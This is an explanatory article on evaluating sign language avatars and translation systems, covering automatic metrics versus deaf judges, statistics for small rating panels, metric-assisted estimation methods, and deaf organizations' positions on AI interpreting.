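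| Metric | All three systems | Fingerspelling version (average rating 22) | Skipping version (average rating 30) | Direct network (average rating 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pose distance | −0.41 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Tuned pose distance, not adjusted for body size | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Tuned pose distance, adjusted for body size | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| SignCLIP, compared with human signing | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
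| Back-translation scored by BLEU | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Back-translation scored by BLEURT | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Back-translation likelihood | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| One judge compared with another | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The tuned pose distance is not as good as a deaf judge, even though its best overall correlation, 0.76, is almost the same as the 0.77 between two judges. The 0.76 is a correlation with the average of several judges, which is less noisy than one judge's scores. If two judges correlate at 0.77, a single judge should correlate at about 0.85 with the average of four others.

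More importantly, the metric did much worse among clips from the same system. When clips from all three systems are pooled, a metric can do well just by recognizing which system made each one. For example, a program could give every clip its system's average rating of 22, 30 or 5. Its scores would not distinguish better translations from worse ones by the same system. Yet if the three systems contributed equally many clips, and the judges' ratings within each system had a standard deviation of 10 points, the program's scores would correlate with the ratings at about 0.72.

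The tuned pose distance was slightly more informative, but its correlations within the three systems were only 0.11, 0.26 and 0.04. Its high overall correlation came mostly from giving the direct network, whose signing was very bad, much worse scores than the other two. The overall correlation was similar in all three sign languages, between 0.73 and 0.79, but this adds little reassurance because the same three systems produced the clips in each language.

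The standard pose distance showed the opposite pattern. It correlated weakly but positively with the judges' ratings within every system, but negatively overall, because it gave the direct network the best score of the three systems. Five of the other metrics did the same. Two of those were designed to assess students' signing, and their overall correlations were −0.56 and −0.53, so a metric that works for people practicing individual signs can evidently fail badly on sentences produced by a machine.

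The tuning on single signs didn't show which metric to use for sentences either. The version of pose distance that adjusted for body size was slightly better at finding signs, but its overall correlation with the judges was only 0.43.

The back-translation likelihood was the most consistent metric, and Jiang and colleagues recommend it wherever a good sign-to-text model is available. Its 0.58 within the direct network can exceed the 0.22 between judges because a metric can track an average better than two noisy judges track each other. Some of the 0.58 may come from sentence length. If the likelihood is summed over the whole sentence, as the published values suggest, long sentences will score low however well the avatar signs them, and systems may also translate them worst.

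### Two similar systems and one bad clip

A railway company that already has a working avatar will probably need a metric to choose between this year's version and last year's, and only rarely to identify a terrible system.

For example, the judges preferred the skipping version of the gloss-based system to the other version, but only 6 of the 14 metrics scored it higher, slightly fewer than the 7 expected by chance. The two versions were not tested on exactly the same clips, so a few of these comparisons might change in a stricter test.

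The back-translation likelihood was one of the eight scores that rated the fingerspelling version higher, and it did so by a wide margin. A reasonable explanation is that fingerspelling a word keeps its information, and a program can read any number of letters, while the judges found long stretches of fingerspelling frustrating. The program was not obviously wrong about the meaning, but its score measured something other than what the judges cared about, and a company would want to know that before choosing.

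Catching individual bad translations is harder still. Suppose the company has a thousand announcements and asks its only deaf translator to check the hundred with the worst scores. A random hundred would include about 10 of the hundred worst announcements. If the scores follow a bell curve and the metric correlates with quality at 0.26, as the tuned pose distance did for the skipping version, the selected hundred would include about 20. If the correlation is 0.49, as it was for the likelihood on the same version, they would include about 32. Checking those hundred would be a sensible use of the translator's day, since it would catch about three times as many of the worst announcements as a random check, but most of them would still go out unchecked.

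### Trusting a metric because it was once right

Researchers trust a metric when its scores match those of a few judges on a few systems. People most want to use it where they have no judges, for a new system, another sign language or a specialized topic, but the original comparison did not cover those cases. The only direct way to check whether the metric works there would be to compare its scores with those of the judges it is supposed to replace.

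The errors that matter also change as systems improve. The systems in the study by Jiang and colleagues averaged no more than 30 out of 100 and made many hand errors, so a metric that considers only hands could do well. Once avatars get the hands right, more of the remaining errors will be missing headshakes and eyebrow movements. Although its earlier correlation of 0.76 will still be in the literature, the same metric will then give nearly perfect scores to signing that means the opposite of the text.

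Back-translation can also be circular because of shared training data. In the 2020 proposal, the researchers trained the generator and the back-translation system on the same weather forecast videos. If those videos pair a sign with the wrong German word, both systems learn the mistake. The generator produces the wrong sign, the back-translation system turns it back into the intended word, and the mistake doesn't lower the score.

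*BackTranslation2.0* (Cory, Ivashechkin and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the method less dependent on one translator. The program first runs separate tools that extract evidence about signs, the use of space, handshapes, movement and picture quality. Language models then compare these results with each other and with what they expect from the grammar, including for non-manual features and the direction of verbs such as "give". Fixed formulas turn the findings into scores for grammar, the form of the signs, fluency of movement and visual quality, plus an overall score. Linguists and deaf experts developed the rating protocol, and native deaf signers used it to rate a collection of clips in British Sign Language.

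Cory and colleagues report a strong correlation with the raters on all four scores, in a comparison with six other metrics. The design is the most promising here for text-to-sign translation, because it checks for what hands-only distance and word counts leave out, and a developer can see which finding lowered a score. But a strong correlation can again come from large differences between systems, so anyone comparing similar systems should ask for the correlation within each system. A developer would also have to build tools for each additional sign language, then find deaf raters to check them.

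### When developers aim at the score

A metric becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to improve a system, because choosing whatever scores highest exaggerates progress even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer generates 100 versions of an announcement and keeps the one with the best score. On average, that version will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the metric's correlation with quality is 0.26, the expected improvement in quality is 0.26 × 2.5, or about 0.65 standard deviations, which is about a quarter of the apparent gain.

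That calculation assumes that the metric's mistakes are random, but a system can learn to produce exactly what a metric overrates. The direct network that averaged 5 out of 100 may be an example. Jiang and colleagues trained it to minimize the squared distance between its poses and a human signer's. When such a model cannot predict which of two signs should come next, it keeps its average error low by producing a movement between them, which is usually neither sign. The standard pose distance gave this network the best score, 0.29, compared with 0.60 and 1.65 for the other two systems (lower is better).

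The same thing happens with a metric called FID, which compares the overall statistics of many generated movements with those of real ones but does not check whether each movement fits its sentence. *Conditional Collapse in Sign Language Production* reports that the version of a system with the best FID produced movements that clustered most tightly around the average and depended least on the text, so choosing a version by FID would have meant keeping the least useful one.

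A metric is suspect when it rates a machine above fluent signers. *Continuous 3D Multi-Channel Sign Language Production via Progressive Transformers* (2021) reports that generated signing did better in back-translation than the human signing it had learned from. The researchers believe their system smoothed away jitter that tracking software had added to the human recordings. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that part of the score measured smoothness. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a SignCLIP score that compares signing directly with text gave human signing 74.2 and the two gloss-based versions 75.6 and 76.5, while the deaf judges gave them 77, 22 and 30 respectively.

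### What signers can still check

Occasional ratings by qualified judges can show whether a metric still works, provided the judges rate the current system. Old ratings of old systems cannot reveal a new kind of error. The company should calculate the correlation within the version it plans to use, and again after any major change. If four judges each rate 200 clips at 100 clips an hour, that takes eight hours of work, or about 320 dollars at the rate Jiang and colleagues paid. A correlation of 0.26 would then have a margin of error of about 0.13, which is enough to distinguish a useless metric from a good one. (The same ratings can help correct the metric's average score.)

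Some of those clips should be a random sample, because judges who see only low-scoring clips won't discover what the metric overrates. Others should be the highest-scoring clips, because a system that has learned to exploit the metric will produce bad translations with high scores. The developer should not tune the system on the rated clips, because that would make the next check too easy.

Judges can also create a test that stays useful longer than their ratings. A deaf translator could record 50 correct announcements, then record each again with one deliberate error, such as a wrong platform, a missing headshake or a question signed as a statement. A useful metric should score the wrong version clearly lower. Anyone can then run the test on a new metric without taking up more of the translator's time, and a metric that measures only the hands would fail to detect the missing headshakes.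 But the test covers only errors someone thought to include, so it doesn't replace checking the system's actual output.

A metric can't be checked against signers' judgments in a language without available judges. A developer could take a metric checked by deaf signers in Switzerland, apply it to a village sign language, and get a score for every clip, but nobody involved would know whether a high score meant good signing.

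## How far a small panel's ratings can be stretched

A railway company asks seven deaf judges to rate 200 clips of its signing avatar, and the average rating is 60 out of 100. A different set of 200 announcements would have changed the average a little, and seven different judges would have changed it too. Rating more clips reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of announcements, but the company needs more judges to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judges, and there may be no others to hire.

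### Too few clips or too few judges

If every judge rates every item (here, a clip), the uncertainty in the average has three parts:

variance of the average = judge variance / judges + item variance / items + residual variance / (judges × items)

Judge variance comes from differences in strictness, since a harsh judge scores everything lower. Item variance comes from real differences in quality between clips. The residual is whatever is left, such as a lapse of attention or one judge's dislike of a particular sign. The standard error is the square root of the total. It is roughly how far the panel's average is likely to be from the average all possible judges would give to all possible announcements.

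Suppose the three standard deviations are 6, 20 and 20 points (invented numbers). With seven judges and 200 clips, the variance is 36/7 + 400/200 + 400/1,400, or about 7.4, so the standard error is about 2.7 points.

| Judges | Clips | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 200 | 1,400 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 200 | 2,800 | 2.2 |

Using ten times as many clips would lower the standard error only from 2.7 to 2.3, and no number of clips could take it much lower. Doubling the number of judges would lower it slightly more, with a fifth as many ratings. Adding judges helps more, even though the judges in the example differ far less than the clips do, because there are only seven judges to average over.

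An analyst who treated the 1,400 ratings as independent, ignoring that they came from the same few judges, would get a standard error of 0.8. The company would then believe its average was accurate to within about 1.5 points, when the real margin is more than 5.

The company also has to use the same few people to estimate how much judges differ in strictness. If seven judges' strictness has a standard deviation of 6, the standard deviation among judges in general could plausibly be from about 4 to 13. With two judges, the range is too wide to be useful.

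Comparing two versions of an avatar is easier. If one panel of seven rates last year's version and another panel rates this year's, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 3.9. If the same seven judges rate both, each judge's strictness cancels out and the standard error falls to 2.1, as long as no judge has a general preference for one version's style. Using the same announcements for both versions should lower the error further.

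### Whom the result is about

The seven judges may be the only people in the country who can do this work. If so, and if the company wants to know what the country's qualified judges think of its avatar, it has asked all of them. Differences between judges then no longer add to the standard error, which is 1.5. If seven of eight such people took part, the standard error is 1.7. Survey researchers make the same correction when they have interviewed most of a small population.

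The company probably cares more about its passengers. The formula treats the judges as a random sample of the people the result is about, but professional translators don't represent deaf passengers. They read the written language well and may be used to working out what an awkward signer meant. If they can follow an announcement that many passengers can't, their average will be too high, and the standard error won't include that mistake. Jiang and colleagues had two judges for French Sign Language, and an average could record exactly what both thought and still reveal little about users.

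It makes sense to assess accuracy and comprehension separately. Qualified judges can check whether the avatar signed the platform number in the German text, and it doesn't matter much whom they represent. Passengers can show in a comprehension test whether they understand the announcement, and there are far more passengers than qualified judges. If individual scores on such a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the mean is 5.7 points with seven viewers and 1.9 with 60. The company still has to recruit viewers of different ages and from different regions, because a larger sample drawn from the translators' friends would not represent passengers well.

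### Dividing the clips among the judges

Seven judges with time for 200 ratings each could all rate the same 200 announcement clips, or each could rate a different 200. Rating different clips raises the number covered from 200 to 1,400 and lowers the standard error in the example from 2.7 to 2.4.

The best evidence on how to divide such work among raters comes from written languages. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied professional translators who marked errors in translations from English into German and Chinese. Seven raters worked on German and six on Chinese, about as many as in the larger sign language panels. For each of 181 documents, three raters judged every system's translation. The researchers then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies with different designs.

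The stable ranking probability is how often two simulated studies of the same design gave compatible rankings. If one study found one system significantly better than another, the other study had to put them in the same order. A single reversal among all such pairs counted as failure.

Giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater helped most. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with handing out translations at random. A harsh rater or an unusually difficult document then lowers every system's score. A company comparing two avatars can easily copy this design.

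With a fixed budget, rating many documents once each also worked better than rating half as many twice. Riley and colleagues warn that this might not hold where raters are noisier. But the last term in the formula above depends only on the total number of ratings, so if all seven judges take part either way, rating more clips gives a better average however noisy the judges are.

For German, rankings were more stable when every rater did an equal share of the work, but for Chinese they were more stable when a few raters did most of it. The Chinese raters agreed more than the German ones about the overall order of the systems (a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.69) but less about individual documents (0.29, compared with 0.40). A Chinese rater with many documents therefore ranked the systems much as the others did, while one with only a few could be far off. Riley and colleagues still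 recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce noise.

Like the Chinese raters, the deaf judges in Switzerland agreed fairly well about systems and poorly about clips from the same system. The company might therefore get a stable ranking even if the judges' workloads are uneven. But as the researchers point out, a stable ranking can still be wrong. If the company relies mostly on one judge, its rankings will consistently reflect that judge's taste.

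They also weakly recommend adjusting the scores so that every rater has the same average and spread. This helps most in studies that ignored the other advice. It doesn't suit a company that requires a score of at least 50, because it sets every rater's average to zero.

*SignGPT* used such a design with 12 deaf raters. Each rater scored answers from both the new system and an older one for 250 of the 1,000 questions, so every question had three raters. This follows the advice to give raters equal shares and to show one person all the outputs for a question. The new system averaged 3.67 out of 5 for the appropriateness of its answers, and the older one averaged 2.71.

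The study collected 3,000 ratings of this kind for each system, but from only 12 people. Suppose the raters' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the item and residual standard deviations were 1 point each. The standard error of the 3.67 mean would then be about 0.15, nearly all of it from the raters, whereas treating the ratings as independent would give 0.03. If the same 12 people had rated 3,000 different questions, with one rating per question, the standard error would still be about 0.15. The 0.96 gap between the systems is too large to be explained by differences in strictness, and the same people rated both systems. All 12 were between 20 and 30 years old, and the researchers found them online, so the 3.67 might not hold for older signers.

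The drawback of single ratings for a company that has to approve particular announcements is that if the one judge overlooks a missing headshake, nobody will catch it, and the company can't measure how often that happens. As a compromise, all seven judges could rate the same 50 clips, and each could rate another 150 alone. They would still produce 1,400 ratings, covering 1,100 clips, and the shared ones would show how much the judges disagree.

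### Correcting many machine scores with a few human ones

An automatic metric can score every announcement the company has. Its average may be badly wrong, but the judges' ratings can show by how much. A method called prediction-powered inference makes this correction:

estimate = average machine score on the unrated clips + average of (human score − machine score) on the rated clips

Say the metric gives 10,000 unrated clips an average of 62. On 200 other clips, the judges' average is 48 and the metric's is 60. The metric scores about 12 points too high, so the estimated average for all the announcements is 50.

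The rated clips have to be a random sample. If the company sends its judges the lowest-scoring clips, which is a sensible way to catch mistakes, it can't use those ratings in this simple formula, because the metric may score bad clips too low and good ones too high.

A poor metric can also make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. If human and machine scores both have a standard deviation of 20 but are unrelated, the differences between them have a standard deviation of 28, so a correction based on those differences is noisier than the ratings themselves. Statisticians avoid this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. The corrected estimate gets more weight the better the metric tracks the judges, and no weight if the metric doesn't track them at all.

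The benefit depends on *r*, the correlation between human and machine scores. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that even with unlimited machine scores, each human rating (or "label") becomes worth at most 1 / (1 − *r*²) ratings. The table applies this limit to 200 rated clips, using some of the correlations that Jiang and colleagues found within single systems. Those are rank correlations, so the results are approximate.

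| Metric | *r* | Gain | What 200 rated clips are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned pose distance, fingerspelling version | 0.11 | 1.01 | 202 |
| Tuned pose distance, skipping version | 0.26 | 1.07 | 215 |
| Back-translation likelihood, skipping version | 0.49 | 1.32 | 263 |
| Back-translation likelihood, direct network | 0.58 | 1.51 | 301 |
| Invented metric | 0.70 | 1.96 | 392 |
| Invented metric | 0.90 | 5.26 | 1,053 |

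The tuned pose distance would save almost no work for a company estimating the quality of one avatar. The company needs the correlation among that avatar's own clips, but the reported correlation of 0.76, which would imply a gain of 2.4, is across all three systems.

Even these gains apply only to the uncertainty about clips. In the example with seven judges and 200 clips, a metric with a correlation of 0.58 would lower the standard error from 2.7 to 2.6. A metric that matched the panel perfectly would lower it only to 2.3, because it would also reproduce the panel's strictness. Prediction-powered inference has the same effect as rating more clips, which doesn't help much when the panel is small.

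For sign languages, a company can usually meet the method's conditions because it can choose clips at random and compute as many machine scores as it likes. But it lacks a metric good enough to make the effort worthwhile.

### Why the saving is rarely more than half

A better metric would help, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the gain that applies to many machine judges. They consider verdicts with two values, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and assume that people label a uniform random sample of cases. If the machine's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system's outputs are, then *r*² can't exceed 0.5, and adding the machine's verdicts can at most double the effective number of human labels. For two-valued verdicts, prediction-powered inference is also the best of the methods that give the right answer on average without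 modeling individual cases, so switching to another such method wouldn't raise the limit.

Suppose an avatar translates 80 percent of announcements acceptably. A machine judge catches every bad translation but also rejects a quarter of the good ones, so it is right 80 percent of the time. Here *r*² is 0.375, and 200 human verdicts combined with the machine's are as informative as 320 human verdicts alone. That is a useful saving, but the company still needs human judges.

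The limit of two can still apply when most translations are bad. The assumption about the system's own performance seems not to fit today's avatars, many of which are poor. If only 20 percent of translations are acceptable, a machine judge could easily be right more often than that. But swapping "acceptable" and "unacceptable" throughout changes neither the agreement nor the correlation, so the limit also holds if the judge is right no more often than the share of unacceptable translations, here 80 percent. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time does no better than a rule that rejects everything. To exceed the limit, the machine has to be right more often than a rule that always gives the more common verdict.

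High agreement with the judges is therefore not enough for a program to save labels. If 90 percent of an avatar's translations are acceptable, a program that approved 90 percent of clips at random would agree with the judges 82 percent of the time. It would also get the avatar's acceptance rate right. But its approvals would have zero correlation with the judges' ratings, so it would save no labels.

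In tests on written questions, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when strong language models judged a much weaker one. Other researchers rarely found gains above 1.5. A 2018 study using the automatic metrics of the time reduced the number of ratings needed by only about 10 percent. Current models are far better judges than the ones in these experiments, but the systems they judge are also far better, and the proof depends on how the judge compares with the system it judges.

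The limit is looser when checking an output is easier than producing it. If the machine judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each human label can be worth up to four. This might be realistic for narrow checks. A program that only has to recognize which platform number an avatar signed has a much easier task than the avatar, and might do it well enough to make most of the human labels unnecessary, though it wouldn't check the rest of the announcement. Machine judges that give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no can also do somewhat better, although Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit of two for prediction-powered inference with such scores.

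### Letting a machine take a judge's place

A company might prefer to know whether a machine is as good as one of its judges. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the machine with each human in turn.

The test leaves out one judge, then checks whether that judge's score or the machine's is closer to the remaining judges' scores on each clip. Suppose two judges gave a clip 70 and 60, the left-out judge gave it 40, and the machine gave it 55. The machine is closer to the remaining judges, so it wins that clip. Across all the clips, the test compares how often the machine was at least as close as the left-out judge with how often that judge was at least as close as the machine. It repeats this for every judge, and the machine passes if it does well enough against at least half of them.

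"Well enough" includes an allowance for the fact that machines are cheaper. For experts, Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If an expert is at least as close as the machine on 75 percent of clips, and the machine is at least as close as the expert on 60 percent, the machine can still pass, given enough clips. (The figures add up to more than 100 percent because ties count for both.) This allowance is reasonable for labeling research data. For railway announcements, it could let through a machine noticeably worse than the person it replaces.

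The test needs at least three judges, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. In nine of the ten datasets the researchers tried, at least one language model passed with at least one of the prompting methods. On pictures of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on questions about color but struggled with shape. A machine might similarly judge smooth movement well and grammar badly, so the company should test each separately.

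Sign language panels only partly meet these conditions. Switzerland's Italian and Swiss German panels were large enough, but the French panel, with two judges, was not. Disagreement also matters, because when the remaining judges are inconsistent, it is hard to show that anyone's ratings are close to theirs, so even a good machine may fail.

The original test also needs the same people to rate every item, according to Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*. Their newer version drops that requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the machine's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by up to a tenth. If human agreement is 0.36, for example, disagreement is 0.64, so agreement with the machine included may fall to about 0.30. (The researchers use a different coefficient from kappa, but it works in a similar way.)

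The newer test needs about 100 items with at least three ratings each, which the design of *SignGPT* would satisfy. Human agreement should be at least 0.2, because the test's allowance grows as raters disagree more. Below about 0.1, even a machine that answers at random can pass. Noisy ratings have the opposite effect on the original test, making it too hard to pass.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. With each model's best prompting method, 95 of 201 combinations passed the test. The test worked well on one collection of photographs where the right answers were known. It passed eight of the nine machine judges that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But none of the collections involved sign language, and human agreement on the only one with video was 0.04.

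Neither test catches mistakes that the machine shares with the judges. If both overlook missing headshakes, they will agree. The tests can also miss disagreement from a minority of judges. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a machine that followed the larger of two groups of annotators usually passed. With five judges from the north and two from the south, a machine that could assess only northern signs might well pass. Testing each region separately would solve this, but it requires three southern judges for every clip, and the company has only two.

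Passing shows only that a machine can stand in for one judge, not that it can replace the panel. Judges' strictness had a standard deviation of 6 points in the earlier example. If the machine's strictness is typical of a judge's, its average rating has a standard error of at least 6 points, even if it rates a million clips. Seven people rating 200 clips would have a smaller error. The company could use their ratings to correct the machine's, but that is prediction-powered inference, which still requires the panel.

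### People who can only rule things out

People who don't know the right answer can sometimes tell that a particular answer is wrong. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who doesn't know what a patient has but is sure it isn't heart disease. They show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

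Their method is for multiple-choice questions with one right answer and one expert for each option. For each question, the researcher picks an expert at random and asks whether that expert's option is correct. A "yes" gives the answer, and a "no" rules out one option. Among the questions with a "no", the researcher counts how often the AI system avoided the option that the expert had ruled out. If this share is *q* and there are *K* options, then:

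accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 93.3 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 80 percent. A system that guesses at random avoids it 75 percent of the time, for an estimated accuracy of 25 percent, and one that is always wrong avoids it two thirds of the time, for an estimated accuracy of 0 percent.

With four options, each percentage point of error in *q* becomes three points of error in the accuracy. A researcher therefore needs 1 + (*K* − 2) / accuracy labels that rule out an option to match the precision of one ordinary label. For a system that is right 80 percent of the time, that is 3.5 labels with four options and 11 with ten.

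These conditions would hold for a program that identifies which of four sign languages a person is using. The researcher could find one fluent signer of each language, rather than someone who knows all four, then pick one of these signers at random for each clip and ask, "Is this your language?"

The method's assumptions don't hold for translation. A translation isn't a choice from a short list, and several translations can be right. More importantly, the method relies on experts who each know a different part of the problem. A cardiologist and an oncologist who don't sign lack the same skill, so neither can rule anything out from a video of a patient signing.

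People with partial knowledge can still save qualified judges some time in a simpler way. Deaf signers who don't read German could first watch 200 randomly chosen clips and reject those that make no sense as signing. If they reject 60, the bilingual judges have 140 left to compare with the German text. If the judges accept 100 of those, an estimated half of the avatar's announcements are acceptable. The judges should also watch a few of the rejected clips, in case the signers came from a region where some of the signs are unfamiliar. The signers can't detect a wrong platform number if the avatar signs it clearly, so all clips with that error will be among the 140 left for the judges.

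## Deaf people's distrust and the authority to judge

Every way of getting more out of a small panel assumes that deaf people will agree to sit on one, and some refuse. Others might rate the railway company's avatar highly and still not want to see it at a station. Those views are consistent, because using the avatar there can be a bad plan even if it translates accurately.

### What people distrust

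Someone who doesn't trust sign language AI may expect it to get the meaning wrong, or expect hospitals and governments to use it as an excuse to stop paying for interpreters. Or they may object that hearing people choose the projects, own the systems and keep the profits.

Greater accuracy addresses only the worry about wrong translations, and it can give deaf people more reason to fear losing their interpreters. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 appointments with deaf patients. It finds an interpreter for 600 of them, and in the other 400 the patient and doctor write notes. The patient and doctor understand each other in 97 percent of the interpreted appointments and 60 percent of the others (invented numbers). The hospital then buys a translation system.

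| How the hospital uses the system | Successful appointments if the system works 80% of the time | Successful appointments if it works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 822 | 822 |
| Only where there is no interpreter | 902 | 942 |
| For everyone, instead of interpreters | 800 | 900 |

With the weaker system, replacing the interpreters makes things worse than before, and someone may notice. With the better system, the hospital can drop its interpreters, save their fees and truthfully report that more appointments now go well. But another 42 appointments would have gone well if it had kept the interpreters, and the patients who used to have an interpreter are worse off.

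In *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Union of the Deaf, Venade (2025) observes that companies often offer AI as a cheap replacement for interpreters and a way to satisfy accessibility rules. Government departments are the largest buyers of British Sign Language interpreting, and the British Deaf Association (2025) fears that companies will sell them systems that sound cheap but create costs later.

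The objection to hearing control has even less to do with accuracy. The owner of a flawless system could still have trained it on deaf people's videos without their permission and kept all the profits. The British Deaf Association asks who gave permission for the recordings behind these systems and where the profits will go. It says technology companies frequently approach it with little understanding of the language or the community. Many are applying for government money, which officials too often grant without any deaf input.

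The Association also questions the choice of problem. Most of the British work translates English into signing, as though deaf people mainly needed to receive messages from the hearing majority. Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024) made a similar complaint in *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*. They reviewed 101 papers and found too much focus on communication barriers as hearing researchers perceive them, unrepresentative data, and labels with little basis in linguistics. They want deaf researchers to lead the field.

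The linguist Julie Hochgesang, who co-wrote that paper, also appears in *ASL and AI tools*, a Gallaudet University position statement in American Sign Language. Hochgesang explains there that AI is essentially automation and that "AI" is a marketing term. Some of the work it automates belongs to deaf people, who produce translations as well as receive them. *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (Tang and Piper, 2026) studies the translating that deaf content creators in China already do online.

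### Where deaf organizations draw the line

The World Federation of the Deaf's *WFD and WASLI Statement on Avatar* (2018), written with the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters, accepts avatars for fixed, pre-recorded information, such as where to check in at a hotel or queue at a station, provided that deaf people have advised on the signed sentences. It does not accept them for live or interactive use. According to a summary the British Deaf Association published at the time, the two organizations were responding to how public authorities were deciding where to use avatars.

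Several of their reasons concerned what the technology could do in 2018. No collection, for example, had enough of the signs and variants that different social groups use, and avatars could translate only from speech to signing. Those reasons have weakened since. As systems improved, an organization would have to reconsider its position if it had objected only on such grounds, but not if it had objected on grounds of rights.

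The European Union of the Deaf relies much more on rights. Its framework calls for "inclusion, not substitution", and says AI should be one option among many and must not undermine human interpreters in legal, medical, educational and democratic settings. It also says developers must work with deaf communities throughout, pay signers fairly for their data, and ask them again before using a recording for a new purpose. Developers would need separate written permission to clone anyone's face or signing style.

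The British Deaf Association is "in principle, neither for or against" AI in British Sign Language. It thinks the technology is coming regardless and could do a lot of good, for example by translating government websites that nobody would otherwise translate. It says avatars on station displays appear to work effectively, which is more favourable than the German headset study would suggest, though that study tested a different avatar. But it wants a framework for quality and safety, with deaf signers as the main decision-makers.

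Some of the harms it warns of would not appear in any accuracy score. An avatar could translate every sentence acceptably into the most common variety of British Sign Language and still, over the years, help drive out regional signs. Systems trained mostly on English could make the grammar of signing more like English. Companies might also prefer to support only American Sign Language or International Sign, because supporting fewer languages costs less.

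The Association also points out that interpreters ask for and provide clarification as well as translating. One deaf contributor to its discussions asked, "If you ask the AI interpreter questions, can they reply?" A current language model could reply, but it is less clear that it would notice when a patient and a doctor were misunderstanding each other, and interrupt.

A US task force on AI interpreting wanted to survey the communities it would affect. To do this properly, the task force brought in deaf people and others close to deaf communities, who formed their own advisory group. The Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting's *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI* summarizes what users of American Sign Language interpreting told the group. The users emphasized the social side of interpreting almost as much as the quality of the technology, and the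 group concluded that automated interpreting needs regulation. This suggests that better translations alone would not resolve their concerns.

The group later became the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (2024), which works on standards. Its members have interests on both sides. The presenters of Killian, Grieser and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, included the head of the American interpreters' registry and the head of technology at a sign language AI company.

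| Organization | Uses it accepts | Where it draws the line | Who should have a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Federation of the Deaf and the interpreters' association | Fixed, pre-recorded customer information | Live or interactive signing | Deaf people advise on the sentences |
| European Union of the Deaf (Venade) | AI that complements interpreters | Undermining interpreters in critical settings | Deaf communities develop systems jointly |
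| British Deaf Association | None ruled in or out in principle | Use without safeguards for quality and safety | Deaf signers are the main decision-makers |
| Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology | Systems that meet standards of equity | Automated interpreting without regulation | Deaf organizations, universities and sign language associations |

The 2018 line between fixed and live signing is mostly based on whether a translation can be checked. A deaf translator can watch a recorded announcement before the public does, but nobody can check a live translation in time. A line based on stakes would depend instead on how much harm a wrong translation could do. The two rules can conflict, because recorded instructions for taking a drug are fixed but dangerous to get wrong, while small talk between neighbors is live but mostly harmless. A careful institution would consider both, and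 allow live translation only where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct.

### Who answers and who stays away

Surveys find both support and distrust, often in the same people. For instance, the signers in the Dutch hospital study were more open to avatars for travel information than for use in hospitals. Deaf Connect's *Sign Language AI and SignGemma* reports that Deaf people in Australia had mixed reactions to SignGemma, a translation model Google announced in 2025.

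The case for the technology is strongest where no interpreter is available for it to replace. Tran, Ladner and Bragg, in *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*, start from the fact that millions of people mainly use a sign language and do not have enough interpreting. Some people may want a machine even when an interpreter is available. A deaf contributor to the British discussions suggested that AI could protect confidentiality in new ways, which matters in a community where the interpreter at the clinic may also be an acquaintance.

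Opinions probably also vary by country. The World Federation of the Deaf's *WFD Position Paper on Accessibility* (2019) notes that the interpreting profession is more developed in some countries than in others. Where trained interpreters are scarce, people have more to gain from a mediocre system and fewer jobs to defend. A worldwide average would hide these differences, so it helps that *Nothing about us without us* (2025), a survey of deaf and hard of hearing people in many countries, shows where the participants it quotes come from.

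That survey's researchers used Google Translate to put some of deaf people's comments about machine translation into English. This is reasonable for written languages, because many bilingual readers could catch a mistake. But those answers must have been in writing, so the survey could easily have missed people who find writing difficult.

People who refuse to answer cause a bigger problem. If a company invites 200 signers to a survey and 60 reply, 45 of them in favor of its avatar, it can report 75 percent approval. Approval among all 200 could be anywhere from 22.5 to 92.5 percent, depending on what the other 140 think. If 40 percent of those 140 would have approved, the overall rate is about 50 percent. People who consider such surveys a public relations exercise have a good reason to ignore them, so those who didn't reply are unlikely to hold the same views as those who did.

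A few refusals can skew the average rating from a small panel of qualified judges. Say a country has eight qualified people, five of whom would give the avatar 60 out of 100 and three of whom would give it 30. Their average would be about 49. If the three critics refuse to help a company they distrust, the average rises to 60, and the remaining five may agree so closely that nothing looks wrong. None of the statistical methods for small panels can recover the missing ratings.

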